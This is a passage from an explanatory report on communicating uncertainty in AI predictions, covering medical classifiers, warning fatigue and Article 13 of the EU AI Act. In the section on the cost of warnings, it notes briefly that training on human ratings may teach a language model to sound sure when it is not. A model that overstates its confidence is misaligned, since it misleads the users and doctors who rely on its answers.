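The number of similar patients helps a doctor weigh the classifier's estimate against other evidence. If one of the 8 patients needed urgent treatment, Laplace's rule gives 2/10, or 20%, but the true frequency could easily be anywhere from 3% to 48%. Suppose the doctor has treated 30 comparable patients, 15 of whom needed urgent treatment. Pooling the two groups gives 17/40, or about 43%. If the classifier had instead learned from 2,000 similar patients, 400 of whom needed urgent treatment, the pooled estimate would be 20.5%, and the doctor's experience would hardly change it. Pooling assumes that the doctor's patients are comparable and that the doctor doesn't remember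 bad outcomes better than good ones. When the number is large, there is also the risk described in the previous section, that readers mistake precise knowledge of a group for certainty about one patient.

Naming the missing information tells the doctor what to find out. Suppose a quarter of patients with the same record take blood thinners, and 50% of those patients need urgent treatment, compared with 10% of the others. The average is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%, and asking the patient about blood thinners would change the estimate to either 50% or 10%. In practice, the doctor would have to guess the size of the change, because if the hospital had recorded blood thinner use for enough patients to know these figures, the developer could have included it as a feature.

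This message has the strongest indirect support, because the study of bleeding patients found that doctors can have relevant information the score lacks. The developer must know what is missing, though, and can't learn that from an ensemble's outputs. For the patient with only 8 similar cases, the developer could combine the last two messages: "About 2 in 10, based on only 8 similar patients and not counting blood thinners."

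### The cost of constant warnings

If every prediction came with a low-confidence warning, people might stop reading the warnings. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that language model services already warn all users that answers may contain mistakes, yet users often accept wrong answers without checking.

Frequent warnings can also make people less willing to use a system, which gives developers a reason to leave them out. In the medical search experiment, first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system. General hedges did not, but they also improved accuracy less. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found a similar bias against texts that express uncertainty in the human ratings that developers use to train language models. Training on such ratings may teach a model to sound sure.

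Many warnings will also be false alarms. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) considers a model that is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce the error rate to 5%, it would have to withhold more than half of its right answers, because its confidence doesn't separate right from wrong answers well enough. Suppose the model gives 100 answers and adds warnings instead. For only 5% of the answers without a warning to be wrong, at most about 37 right answers and 2 wrong ones can go without. A user who checked the other 61 would find that 38 of them were right.

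The experiments suggest using specific warnings sparingly. A developer could show a frequency with every prediction, add the number of similar cases only when it is small, and mention blood thinners only when knowing whether the patient takes them could change the decision to admit the patient. Nobody has tested this combination, so a hospital should try it with its own doctors first.

### What Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires

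Some limits apply to every prediction a system makes, and the provider can explain them once, in the instructions. Article 13 of the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) requires this for high-risk systems, which include many that companies use in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. The provider must give the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, clear instructions that cover:

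- the system's intended purpose, its tested level of accuracy and how the provider measured it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy;
- known or foreseeable circumstances in which using the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people, and information about the input data and the data used for training and testing;
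- where applicable, information that helps the deployer to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

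Article 13 covers much of the information a hospital would need to work out where a classifier deserves less confidence. Accuracy figures for particular groups could have revealed the differences between patients in the intensive care study, and information about the training data could show that the sample contained few people with a rare disease. But the Article doesn't require a confidence for each prediction or an explanation of why confidence is low. LaRocco and colleagues see the same gap in US rules, which rely on overall performance measured before a system enters use.

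Telling people a system's overall accuracy doesn't ensure that they use its answers well. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that an AI system had been right about 76% of the time. After they saw its answers, their accuracy rose to only 49.8%, and explanations did not raise it further. Unless the test cases were unusually hard for the system, participants would have done much better by copying every answer.

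The instructions also go to the hospital, not directly to the doctor who sees the prediction. For a classifier with the same nine inputs as the bleeding score, the instructions could list those inputs, and the hospital could tell its doctors that blood thinner use is not one of them. Article 13 would not require the system to remind a doctor of this when the patient takes blood thinners.
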